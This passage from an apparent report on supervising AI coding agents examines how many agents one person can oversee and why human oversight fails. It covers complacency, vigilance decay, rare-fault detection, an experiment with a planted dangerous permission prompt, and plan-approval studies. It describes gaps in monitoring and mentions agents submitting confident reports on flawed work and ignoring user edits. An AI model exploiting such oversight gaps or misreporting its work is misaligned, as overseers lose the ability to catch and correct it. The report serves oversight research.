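The same people with the same controls could therefore have a fan-out below two or above nine. Olsen and Wood did not report a plateau, although Becker, Ertel and McLurkin (2014), in *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments*, credit them with finding one at about eight robots, after which extra robots brought diminishing returns. Olsen and Wood only describe how one could search for a plateau, using a range of 4 to 12 robots as a hypothetical example, and then explain that they chose a less demanding method. No single number from these races would suit a software team, because fan-out changed so much with the robot, the maze and the screen.

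When Olsen and Wood tripled the speed of the bouncing robots, fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.97 because the robots needed new instructions sooner. A faster model would reduce our manager's fan-out in the same way. If agents finished the same 27 minutes of work in 9 and each report still took the manager 3 minutes, fan-out would drop from 10 to 4, but the four agents would still supply 20 reports an hour. The amount of reviewed work a team can deliver therefore depends on the manager's interaction time, and the number of agents is a poor guide to it.

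Interaction time probably increases with team size. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. More robots make choosing and recalling harder. If our manager's interaction time were three minutes with one agent and rose by ten seconds for each additional agent, fan-out would be 7.6 instead of 10.

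People's trust in a robot also affects its neglect time. Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time by letting robots run with nobody in charge. The times they got were too high, because real users stepped in early when they saw a dead end or doubted that the robot would cope. An agent that can work alone for an hour has a neglect time of ten minutes if its manager insists on checking it every ten minutes.

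A more capable robot might let people check on it less often. In the experiment reported in *Plan or not* (2014), 19 students each worked with one simulated robot for 20 minutes, searching an office building for casualties while also solving puzzles. They spent about 43% of their time on robots that could plan and about 60% on robots that could not. Fan-out, the number of robots one person could handle, was 2.30 with planning and 1.66 without. These figures are calculated from the time shares, since nobody ran two robots at once.

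Part of that gain may have come from a difference in how the robots waited. If its human partner didn't respond within ten seconds of an action, a robot with a plan took the next step by itself, while a robot without one kept waiting. For most of the session, people with the planning robot let more and more of its steps pass without responding. This worked well in a simple task where the robot's plans were usually sound, and people with planning robots searched more rooms. But fan-out would also rise if people let bad steps pass, unless the measure included the resulting damage.

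### More output, less awareness

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared a fan-out estimate with what pilots knew about their fleet. The researchers used times from early trials to calculate that one pilot could supervise 10.6 simulated drones inspecting a group of buildings. Six experienced drone pilots then wore mixed-reality headsets and supervised fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones for seven minutes each, in varying order. The researchers paused each session three times, hid the display and asked questions such as which drones had stopped and why.

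| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drone status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Points inspected by the whole fleet | 198 | 382 | 482 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

The formula did well when judged by output. Ten drones inspected almost twice as many points as five, and output per drone clearly fell only with 15. That decline may be partly due to a shortage of work, since there were only 532 points to inspect. But the pilots' awareness of individual drones had already dropped by a quarter with ten drones, a number the formula allowed, although they still had a fair idea of how the mission was going.

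With larger fleets, the pilots shifted from improving routes to dealing with alerts. One said that with 15 drones his priority was to keep everyone safe, and he had little attention left for strategy. Six pilots are too few for precise figures, and their scores varied widely. Xu and colleagues treat 10.6 drones as an upper bound and 5 to 10 as the practical range.

A manager can run a productive team while losing track of what its members are doing, and nothing in the team's output shows it. For meaningful control, this matters more than the exact number of agents one person can attend to.

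### One command for a hundred robots

Field exercises run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, seem at first to exceed all these limits. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied a "swarm commander" who directed a mixed swarm on missions at Army urban training sites. More than 100 vehicles took part in the final exercise.

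According to Oregon State University, which publicised the study, a commander selected a "play" for the swarm and made small adjustments, as a quarterback might in American football, rather than driving the vehicles. The commanders reported their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes. Adams told Mobility Engineering, in *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, that their estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and that they completed their missions. ZME Science, a popular science site, reports that overload came more from devising new tactics or reconsidering assignments than from the number of robots.

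Another team in the same programme reached a higher number. In *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023) report that one user controlled 84 aircraft and 90 ground vehicles in November 2021. They work for Northrop Grumman, which developed the system, so their report is not independent.

Group commands let the operator attend to groups instead of individual agents. Taranta and colleagues explain that when robots work independently and each needs its own commands, the operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots. It can grow faster if the operator has to coordinate them, as when two vehicles push the corners of one box and keep knocking it out of line. A play moves that coordination into software, so a hundred agents in five groups might take no more attention than five agents.

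One person can direct a large group of agents when one instruction suits the whole group and nobody needs to read a report from each member. Becker and colleagues studied the extreme case, an online game in which players steered up to 500 simulated robots by sending them all the same commands. The robots had no autonomy. Players who had to push an object through a maze were fastest with about 130 robots.

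In another version of the game, players did better when they saw only the swarm's average position and spread than when they saw every robot. They were slowest with a display that drew an outline around the outermost robots. A single robot stuck behind an obstacle could stretch the outline and hide where most of the swarm was. Such an outlier distracts someone steering a swarm, but a manager looking for faults in a billing system needs to find it. A good summary of the other 99 agents could hide it.

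The field exercises give little evidence on this point, because completing a mission does not require knowing what every robot did. A software team can also finish its job with a serious fault in the product. A lead agent might offer the manager something like a play, but this would add another layer of delegation.

### From robots to coding agents

The formula is easiest to apply to the manager's schedule, since ten rounds of three minutes fill half an hour whatever the agents are doing. Neglect time is harder to apply because the manager often cannot see when it has run out. Olsen and Wood could count a robot as active while it was moving. But Olsen and Goodrich warn that apparent progress can mislead even with robots, since a robot may approach its target quickly while heading into a dead end.

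A coding agent can do this for much longer. It might misunderstand a billing rule after five minutes, spend another 22 writing tidy code based on the mistake, and then submit a confident report. The manager hears from it every 27 minutes, but its neglect time in that run was only five minutes. A fan-out of ten calculated from the reporting interval would be too high, and nothing on the manager's screen would show the error.

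Interaction time also depends on what the manager chooses to read. At the reading speed used earlier, a 500-word report takes about two minutes, which leaves one minute to think and reply. If the manager read everything an agent produced, the low estimate of 2,400 words would take ten minutes and reduce fan-out to 3.7. On the high estimate, reading one agent's half hour of output would take more than three hours and reduce fan-out to 1.1. Fan-out for the same agents could therefore range from ten to one, depending on how much of their output the manager reads.

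The robots in these formulas are also interchangeable, but one coding agent may be changing a database while another drafts a customer notice. Switching between such tasks probably takes longer than switching between two robots in the same maze. Grouping similar tasks would help, and so would giving more attention to agents with difficult or risky work. The manager would then have to add up each agent's share of attention, IT / (NT + IT), and keep the total well below one.

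Evidence on current practice suggests small teams. Most of the experienced developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed usually ran three sessions, but this counts open sessions and does not show that they could keep all three up to standard. Brian Elliott, a former Google and Slack executive who advises companies on the future of work, gave a more recent, anecdotal account to a columnist in The Irish Times in 2026. He had heard people say engineers should use ten agents at once, but he has learnt to run two or three at most.

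When runs are short, a person supervising ten agents has much less time for each than a person supervising three. If each agent works for five minutes at a time, someone with three agents can spend two and a half minutes on each agent between its runs. Someone with ten has 33 seconds, which is enough to read about 130 words but leaves no time to think about them.

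## How reliably people notice an agent's mistake

A manager who has time to check an agent's work can still miss a fault in it. The measure of control described earlier accounts for this with the detection rate D, the share of faults shown to a person that they recognise. The worked example assumed a rate of 0.6. Psychologists studied how well people supervise automatic equipment long before coding agents existed, mostly with pilots in mind. One of the newer tests with coding agents, which had more than a thousand participants, found a rate below 0.14.

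### Four ways to miss a fault

Automation complacency means checking a system less because it has usually been right. The manager of the billing project opened the test files behind the first twenty reports, found nothing wrong, and no longer opens the files behind new reports.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's recommendation even when it is wrong. For example, an agent proposes rounding every line of an invoice instead of the total, and explains why fluently. The manager reviews the proposal and agrees, although someone working the question out alone might have noticed that some invoices no longer add up.

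People also get worse at noticing rare events the longer they keep watch, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. It happens even to people who do not trust the machine, because a dull watch tires them. Researchers have observed it in people who look for intruders on computer networks, operate semi-automated trains and monitor industrial plants.

Finally, the manager may have lost situation awareness, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes as perceiving and understanding the relevant state of the environment. A manager who returns to one agent after an hour might read its next command carefully and still approve it, not knowing that another agent has since moved customer records into the table the command deletes.

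These failures look alike from outside, since in each case the manager approves faulty work. A trial could separate them by changing one thing at a time:

| Failure | Comparison that would expose it |
|---|---|
| Automation complacency | The same fault after a run of good work and after a run of mixed work |
| Automation bias | The same work with and without the agent's recommendation |
| Vigilance decrement | The same fault early and late in a session, with equally reliable agents |
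| Loss of situation awareness | The manager's account of what each agent is doing, set against the logs |

The distinction matters when choosing a remedy. A break may restore the manager's attention, but they still won't know what the agents did in the meantime. Complacency can also lower S, the chance that the manager examines the evidence at all, because a complacent manager may stop opening files.

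### Watching a machine that usually works

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, presented what they considered the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the gauges for malfunctions. The routine sometimes missed a malfunction, which the person then had to catch.

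*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment in which 24 adults supervised a computer routine that corrected problems on four gauges. The pointers normally hovered around the middle, but sixteen times every ten minutes, at unpredictable moments, one drifted away. Usually a red light came on and the computer corrected the problem within four seconds. When the routine failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the drifting pointer and press the right key. The researchers had warned participants that the routine was imperfect and that they had to supervise it, but had also told them to concentrate on steering and fuel.

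For one group, the routine caught the same number of malfunctions in every ten-minute block, 14 of the 16 for half the group and 9 of the 16 for the other half. For a second group, the number alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block.

The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but people with the changeable routine caught significantly more of its failures in all eleven blocks that followed. Their detection rate rose above 80% after the fourth block, while the rate for people with the constant routine stayed low. Both groups had done about equally well when they watched the gauges without automation, so skill does not explain the gap. When the researchers switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes, people who had used the constant routine improved but never caught up.

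The 1992 report's explanation draws on psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a view of a device when they first encounter it, and that encountering it again under the same conditions reinforces that view. If the routine keeps changing, they have less chance to form a fixed view.

The constant routine's reliability made no significant difference. People did about as badly with a routine that missed seven malfunctions in ten minutes as with one that missed two. The subgroups were small enough to hide a real difference, but this evidence suggests that steady performance makes people complacent even when it is poor. The researchers suspected that the problem would persist with automation that was right more than 99% of the time, but they did not test this.

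In the 1993 paper, people who had only the gauges to watch detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability was constant. Complacency appeared only when steering and fuel also needed their attention. A manager with ten agents always has other things to attend to. Like the green light, an agent that has gone wrong may also keep indicating that all is well. *Humans and Automation*, a later review, lists how conspicuous a system's state is among the factors that affect monitoring, along with workload, reliability and consistency.

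Coding agents are less consistent than the routine in the simulator. They do well on some tasks and badly on others, and a manager who sees both may stay alert. The result probably applies best when an agent has completed many similar tasks in a row without trouble, which is also when checking its work seems least worthwhile.

### Why a better agent's faults are harder to catch

Suppose the manager takes three minutes to check a report and never misses anything. If one report in ten contains a serious fault, the manager finds one for every half hour of checking. If one in a thousand does, finding one takes 50 hours. Few people would keep up the same effort to find so few faults, and their employer might not want them to.

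Even a manager who never tires has a reason to become less suspicious as faults become rarer. Faulty reports tend to look more suspicious than sound ones, but the two kinds overlap, so the manager needs a threshold for deciding which to question. Suppose p is the share of reports with a fault. According to signal detection theory, a standard mathematical treatment of such judgments, a manager who wants to make as few wrong judgments as possible should question a report only when its appearance is more than (1 − p) / p times as likely for a faulty report as for a sound one. This threshold is 9 when one report in ten is faulty and 99 when one in a hundred is.

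If suspicion follows a normal distribution for both kinds of report, the detection rate is:

D = Φ(d/2 − ln((1 − p)/p)/d)

Here d is the distance between the average faulty report and the average sound one, in standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Every row of the table uses an assumed d of 2, so the manager is equally skilled in each.

| Reports with a fault | Detection rate | Sound reports needlessly questioned | Faults missed per 1,000 reports |
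|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% | 79 |
| 10% | 46% | 1.8% | 54 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% | 9 |

In the bottom row, the manager misses nine faults in ten because nearly every report that looks odd is sound, not because the manager is lazy or tired. Better agents still leave fewer missed faults overall, 9 per thousand reports instead of 54. But this advantage disappears if the company then runs ten times as many agents, since the manager would miss 90 faults in the time it used to take to miss 54. That assumes the manager could even read ten times as many reports.

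The calculation treats a needless question and a missed fault as equally bad. If a missed fault were 99 times as bad, the best threshold in the bottom row would raise detection back to 84%, but the manager would also question 16% of the sound reports. Telling the manager how serious a missed fault is could therefore help, if the company accepts the delays from needless questions.

As an agent improves, its mistakes may become subtler, because the obvious ones are the easiest to train away. If d fell from 2 to 1 while one report in a hundred was faulty, the detection rate in this model would be practically zero. Mitchell and colleagues worry that training could make this worse. If developers treat a user's approval as a sign of success, a tired user who approves fluent summaries teaches the system to produce more of them. Mitchell and colleagues have not measured this risk.

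Mitchell and colleagues also argue that supervising agents erodes people's skills. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this effect in 1983 as an "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the less practised its operator is when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues' evidence includes developers' own accounts and a study of people writing essays with AI, which makes the effect plausible but gives little idea of how fast developers would lose their ability to spot faulty code. They discuss the objection that people will adapt, as they did when they learned to judge search results. They reply that supervising an agent differs from judging a page because the supervisor has to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way.

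### One dangerous command

Claude Code can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an experiment on how carefully people read these requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no harm.

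Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% once a tester had seen 50 or more prompts. An automatic filter blocked 89% of the same commands.

With so many testers, chance would shift the overall rate by only about two percentage points in either direction. It is less clear how well the rate applies to real work. The testers had no stake in the code and no customers to protect, and some may have reasoned, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. The figure may therefore be too low for a manager responsible for a billing system. But people who know someone is evaluating them may also take more care than usual.

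Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so we can learn little from the overall figure about how reliable any one person is. The result would be the same whether 143 careful testers would catch almost anything and the rest almost nothing, or all 1,053 had about a one-in-seven chance of catching a dangerous command. Looking for careful managers would help a company only in the first case, because in the second everyone would be equally likely to notice a mistake.

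The decline during sessions also has several possible explanations. By the time testers had seen 50 prompts, their vigilance may have faded from working longer, or the run of harmless requests may have made them complacent. Unless the dangerous prompt appeared at random, those who got that far may also have been faster clickers from the start. Still, the low rejection rate at the end is hard to dismiss. In ordinary use, people reject about 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts. If the testers rejected harmless commands about as often, after 50 prompts they were hardly more likely to reject a dangerous command than any other.

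Anthropic had an interest in the result, because poor human performance strengthens its case for replacing manual approval with the filter as the default for most individual and team subscribers. It also mentions in the article that business customers who use the filter ship about 25% more code changes. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, nevertheless accepts that people asked to click "OK" every few steps will not do so safely, although he worries about the dangerous commands that the filter let through.

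Using this detection rate in the earlier example of ten agents lowers the chance of control from 14% to 3%. That estimate is probably too low, because the manager in the example spends minutes on a spot check, while a permission prompt may get only a glance. For step approval, however, a detection rate of 0.6 looks very optimistic.

### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Many people have stopped approving individual steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published six months before the experiment, compared Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. In the August article, Anthropic reported that 62% of users had at some point turned off the permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking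 about shell commands.

Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more. People with around ten sessions interrupted it in about 5% of turns (a turn is the agent's work from an instruction until it next stops), compared with about 9% for more experienced users.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee agents. A new user who approves every action has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. On this reading, experienced users' oversight is better targeted because they have moved their attention from routine approvals to the moments that need it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same figures less favorably, pointing out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. One could go further and say that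 these users have largely abandoned oversight and interrupt only when something annoys them.

Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the person was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, the person already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed their mind about the requirements. If these shares hold for experienced users, those users correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns. The study did not measure how many turns needed correcting, so it is unclear whether that is a lot.

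Experience may not have changed people's habits, either. The comparison covers users who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have worked differently from the start. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings steered new users towards approving each step.

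People may also intervene less because an agent needs less help. Anthropic's own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Neglecting the agent would produce the same decline in interventions.

A better test would be to plant the same serious faults in the work of new and experienced users. If experienced users direct their attention well, they should catch more of the faults per hour of supervision than new users, and they should interrupt faulty turns more often than sound ones. If they have given up, they should interrupt both about equally often.

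Until someone runs that test, the permission experiment gives a partial answer. If people who see every prompt reject only about one in seven dangerous commands, a user who turns the prompts off loses little protection. Giving up step approval is therefore poor evidence of carelessness, but it improves oversight only if the user uses the freed attention to look for faults elsewhere.

### Shortcuts in review

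Most of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed never looked at an agent's reasoning unprompted. When they did notice trouble during a run, it was often through a crude sign, such as the agent taking unusually long. They relied on four shortcuts to get through the review afterwards.

Developers who had approved a sensible plan tended to assume that the agent had followed it, and they judged the result on that assumption. One said that he looked at the plan and did not care what the agent did in between.

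Many also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Reading test results is much quicker than reading code, but several developers recognised that this method is only as reliable as the tests. One argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, they could treat the code as a black box. In the billing system, someone would have to think of testing for a double charge before any agent had caused one. If the agent also writes the tests, the code and the tests may contain the same misunderstanding.

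A third habit was to skim lists of functions, summaries of changes or the agent's stated reasons, and look more closely if something seemed out of place. One developer had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through a large change, to check that all the main parts were present and connected. Skimming can reveal a missing file or a pointless function, but it is much less likely to reveal a tax rule applied in the wrong order, because the code looks normal.

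Developers often simply trusted the agent when the work lay outside their knowledge, which the researchers regard as a sign of automation bias. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed.

The researchers disagreed at first about these habits, which one considered risky shortcuts and another saw as ways of coping. After going back over the interviews, they settled on describing them as imperfect but necessary. Agents produce a lot of code, and it is also harder to review than one's own. One developer spent quite a while working out how to change a font size because he had not written the code. Each correction also creates a new version, which the developer may feel obliged to reread in full in case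 the agent changed something else.

This is a fair account of why people use the shortcuts, but it does not make them reliable. Each shortcut checks something easier than whether the work is right, such as whether the plan was good or the tests passed. A shortcut is useful when its result rarely differs from whether the work is actually right, and a manager could measure how often the two differ by reading a sample of the work in full. The interviews do not provide that measurement, because the researchers recorded what developers said they did and did not count the faults the developers missed.

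### Remedies and the evidence for them

Mitchell and colleagues list ways to keep supervisors alert, including planted errors, deliberate delays, breaks and rotation between tasks. They draw on earlier research but do not test any of the remedies with people supervising agents. For some remedies, the best evidence comes from experiments with machines other than AI agents.

Planting known faults in agents' work, suggested earlier as a way to measure control, could also help people miss fewer mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues call such faults canaries and suggest that a manager who misses some should take a break, change tasks or get more training. The method works for measuring detection, since Anthropic's experiment did much the same with its dangerous prompt. It is less clear whether planting faults also makes people better at catching real ones.

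The threshold model suggests that planting faults could help managers catch real ones. If one report in a hundred contains a real fault and the company adds ten reports with planted ones, about 10% of all reports are faulty. A manager who adjusts their threshold to that rate would catch 46% of the real faults instead of 10%, assuming the real faults look like the planted ones. This adds ten reports to read and about two needless questions.

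The flight simulator experiment gives some reason to doubt that planting faults would help. People whose routine failed at a steady rate of seven times in ten minutes caught its failures no better than people whose routine failed twice. Detection improved when the rate kept changing. This suggests planting faults in irregular bursts, but nobody in the experiment was reading code, and the people with a changing failure rate saw genuine failures rather than planted ones. Managers may also learn to recognise planted faults. Mitchell and colleagues add that an employer could misuse the results to rate staff, which might encourage managers to hunt for planted faults and neglect everything else. Someone also has to make sure every planted fault is removed before the billing system goes live.

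Another remedy is to ask the manager for fewer, more important decisions, for instance by presenting a finished piece of work for review instead of requesting approval for every command. The decline from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment partly supports this. But if 17% is about the best people manage with individual commands, they would still let five out of six dangerous ones through if the only change were shorter sessions. The decisions would also have to be of a kind that people take more seriously. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents, although a rejected plan need not contain a fault.

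Limits on load have the strongest experimental support. Parasuraman and colleagues found no complacency when people had only the gauges to watch. In another experiment in the 1992 report, people responded faster to malfunctions on the gauges while the computer handled the steering or the fuel. They may also have caught more malfunctions, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the benefit to accuracy faded with practice. Participants also had to watch for small irregularities in the task the computer was handling, and they recalled noticing half of those in the steering but only a quarter of those in the more complex fuel task.

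Those sessions lasted 30 minutes, and a pointer drifted about every 38 seconds, so they don't show that a manager should do nothing but watch. A manager watching a few reliable agents might wait days for a serious fault, and vigilance tends to fade during such long, uneventful watches. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks and shifts for this reason. A company would have to plant its own faults to find out how long a shift should be for someone supervising coding agents.

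The manager could counter automation bias by writing down a judgment before seeing the agent's recommendation. Mitchell and colleagues report that earlier research favours such interventions, but that people may dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI. Writing down a judgment for every report would also be impractical. The manager might do so only for decisions such as how to calculate tax, where forming an independent view takes a few minutes and a wrong answer affects every customer.

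Active engagement means giving the supervisor part of the work to do. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel and Pinciroli, 2019) reports a study of 14 pairs of students, with each pair directing eight real robots to build a simple structure. In one arrangement, one student told the robots as a group where to carry each object, while the other guided individual robots to place it precisely. In the other, both students could use either method anywhere.

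The students who had given only group instructions were much less involved than their partners. With both methods available, they reported concentrating harder (26 points to 16, on a scale from 14 to 28), gaining somewhat more information, and carrying a heavier mental load (27 points to 15). Their partners reported concentrating less than before, so part of the effect was a fairer division of the work. Patel and Pinciroli asked how aware people felt and recorded how often they used the controls, but did not test whether anyone caught more faults.

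A manager of coding agents could try something similar by writing a small part of the billing system themselves. This might keep their knowledge of the code fresh and help them recognise odd results. But it also adds to the kind of load that made people miss failures in the flight simulator. And if each report takes three minutes to read, every hour the manager spends writing code leaves 20 reports unread.

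## Approving a plan before the work starts

If people judge single commands badly, a manager might do better to judge the plan behind them. Plan approval requires one decision per piece of work, before the agent changes anything. The manager can also reason about what the plan covers, such as which files the agent will change and how it will test them. But in experiments, pilots and users of AI agents often accepted faulty plans.

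### From proposal to execution

Claude Code has a plan mode in which the agent can read a project but cannot edit files until the user accepts a plan. *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, Anthropic's lesson for software teams, explains how to use it. The engineer tells the agent what the change should achieve and asks for a plan that names the files to change, the order of the work and the tests that will show it works. The engineer then asks what the change could break, which step is riskiest and which alternatives the agent passed over, and revises the plan until an engineer who never saw the conversation could do the work from it alone. Once the engineer accepts the plan, the agent writes the code, and the team stores the plan beside it so that a reviewer can compare the two.

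The lesson's sample plan is a few lines long and describes a page where customers check the status of a claim. It lists three files and three steps, includes a warning that an existing service accepts at most 50 requests a second, and names the test for the four possible states of a claim. A reviewer could read it in under a minute, but it leaves most of the decisions about the code to the agent.

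*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype in which a lead agent directs others that browse the web, write code and handle files. Each plan is a list of steps, with a title, details and an assigned agent for each step. The user can edit a step, ask for a different version or accept the plan. The lead agent turns any edits into an updated plan for the user to review, and work starts only once the user accepts the plan. If the lead agent later decides that the plan no longer fits, it drafts a new one and asks for approval again.

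Approval can also set limits that software then enforces. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), a scientist approves a single card before an agent runs experiments on a laboratory instrument. The card lists the samples the agent may use, the objective, the method, and the maximum number of injections into the instrument. Before the card appears, software checks that the instrument can run the method. After approval, the agent works without asking again, and software checks each experiment against the card's terms. If the scientist refuses, the plan remains a draft that the agent can revise.

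### What approval can and cannot settle

A manager who approves a plan can settle the goal, the scope, the method and the resources the agent may use. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of buying a charger for a Surface laptop. The request is unambiguous, but an agent might reasonably plan to look on Amazon, while the user knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells the charger. The manager of the billing project could also decide whether invoices should round each line or only the total, before any code depends on the answer.

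Clarifying an ambiguous request takes little effort at the planning stage. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a workflow in which an agent looks for unresolved choices that would affect the outcome before it carries out a plan. It must ask about them before doing any work that depends on the answers. This helps only with the ambiguities the agent notices.

Approving a plan doesn't settle the details it leaves open. An agent told to "choose a suitable flight" can follow the plan exactly and choose a bad one. Approval also doesn't cover how the agent will try to work around a failed step, or facts that neither the agent nor the manager knew at the start. The agent may also not follow the plan. Several people who tried Magentic-UI found that it followed their plans faithfully, but others complained that it ignored changes they had made.

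### Pilots who agreed too easily

In the 1990s, aviation researchers studied a similar arrangement called management by consent, in which the automation proposes a goal or an action and the pilot has to agree before it goes ahead. *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) distinguishes two kinds of conflict that the pilot should catch. In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is wrong, such as an order to descend to an altitude above the aircraft's current one. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is sound, but the automation does more or less than the pilot expected or carries it out in an unwanted way.

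In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents, each with a different conflict, while responding to air traffic control. The pilots often failed to notice the conflict and let the automation proceed, especially when they were short of time. They were particularly bad at catching implementation conflicts, and missed them most often when the automation did more than they expected.

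One explanation, from Olson (2001) in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, is that pilots of highly automated aircraft no longer scan all their instruments. They check the ones that will confirm that the system is doing what they expect, so they miss extra actions that show up elsewhere. For example, some flight computers delete all the altitude restrictions stored for the descent when a pilot enters a different landing runway, because a new runway often means landing from the opposite direction. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the aircraft to observe those restrictions, but pilots often don't notice that the computer has deleted them.

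Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that high trust in air traffic control was associated with poor detection, but so was low trust in the automation, so general suspicion did not protect the pilots. They lacked an idea of what the system would do next, which they needed to recognise when it did something else.

These results may be too pessimistic for software, because a manager reviewing a plan has more time than a pilot in a descent. But pilots train for years on one type of aircraft, while the manager may never have seen the code that the plan covers.

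### Plausible plans that were wrong

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the closest experiment to plan approval with a language-model agent. Its analysis covers 248 people recruited online, who each worked through six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and repaying a credit card, in a simulated environment. The agent, which ran on the older model GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote a plan for each task and then carried it out step by step. About half the participants could edit the plan before the agent started. Whether or not they could edit the plan, about half could approve or correct each action during the work.

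The researchers chose three tasks where the agent's plan was sound and three where it was flawed. One task with a flawed plan was to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions in a single step, but the system could perform only one action per step, so the agent always left one out.

For each task, participants said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome. The ranges below cover the two groups that could not edit plans, so everyone in them judged the same plans.

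| Task | Plan | People who distrusted the plan | Correct results with no human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging currency | Flawed | 11–20% | 0% |
| Repaying a credit card | Flawed | 11–21% | 78% |
| Booking a TV repair | Flawed | 3–10% | 44% |
| Setting alarms | Sound | 3–6% | 95% |
| Booking flights | Sound | 13–16% | 98% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | Sound | 19% | 6% |

On average, 13% of people distrusted the plans, whether the plans were flawed or sound, so their distrust didn't help identify the flawed ones. He and colleagues think the plans were convincing because they had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the task required. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

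That comparison is a little unfair to the participants. They were asked whether the work would turn out right, and the agent usually repaid the credit card correctly despite the flawed plan, so trusting that plan was reasonable. The currency task's plan could not succeed as written, so the trust that at least 80% of participants placed in it is harder to excuse.

The trip to Japan shows the opposite problem. The plan was sound, and even an expert reviewer would have approved it, but the agent usually picked an itinerary that did not match the request. Across the whole experiment, He and colleagues counted 717 tasks with a plan of the highest quality, and 235 of them still went wrong. In nearly all of these, the agent either filled in a detail incorrectly or failed to produce a valid action.

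Current agents probably make far fewer errors of that kind. They also write more polished plans, which could make the remaining flaws harder to see. The participants earned only an extra five pence for a good plan or a correct result, so someone responsible for real invoices might read more carefully.

### Editing a plan and questioning it

Letting people edit the plans did not solve the problem. Of the 121 participants who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. Their edits raised the share of currency tasks completed correctly from zero to between 10% and 13%. But the edits made all three sound plans worse on average, and the share of correct results on the alarm task fell from about 92% to 78%. Editing also took more mental effort and left people less confident in the plans.

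Mozannar and colleagues report a more encouraging result from tests with simulated users. They gave Magentic-UI 162 questions that called for web research, file reading and sometimes code. It answered 30.3% correctly on its own and 51.9% with help from a second language model, which played the user and had a human-written solution plan for each question. When the simulated user had no plan but ran on a stronger model than the agents, Magentic-UI answered 42.6% correctly.

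Better plans account for only part of these gains. The simulated user could also help when the agents got stuck, and the one with the solution plans supplied the final answer itself in 18% of the tasks. Managers seldom have a written solution, so the test shows that an agent can use good advice but not whether people can give it.

Mozannar and colleagues also watched 12 people run three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting recipes and comparing ticket prices for an aquarium. Participants often edited the plans before work began, usually to add their own preferences. One participant said they were lenient about plans because they didn't know exactly how the system worked. Three found it excessive to approve a new plan after requesting the change themselves. The researchers planted no faults in the plans, so the study cannot show how many flaws people would have caught.

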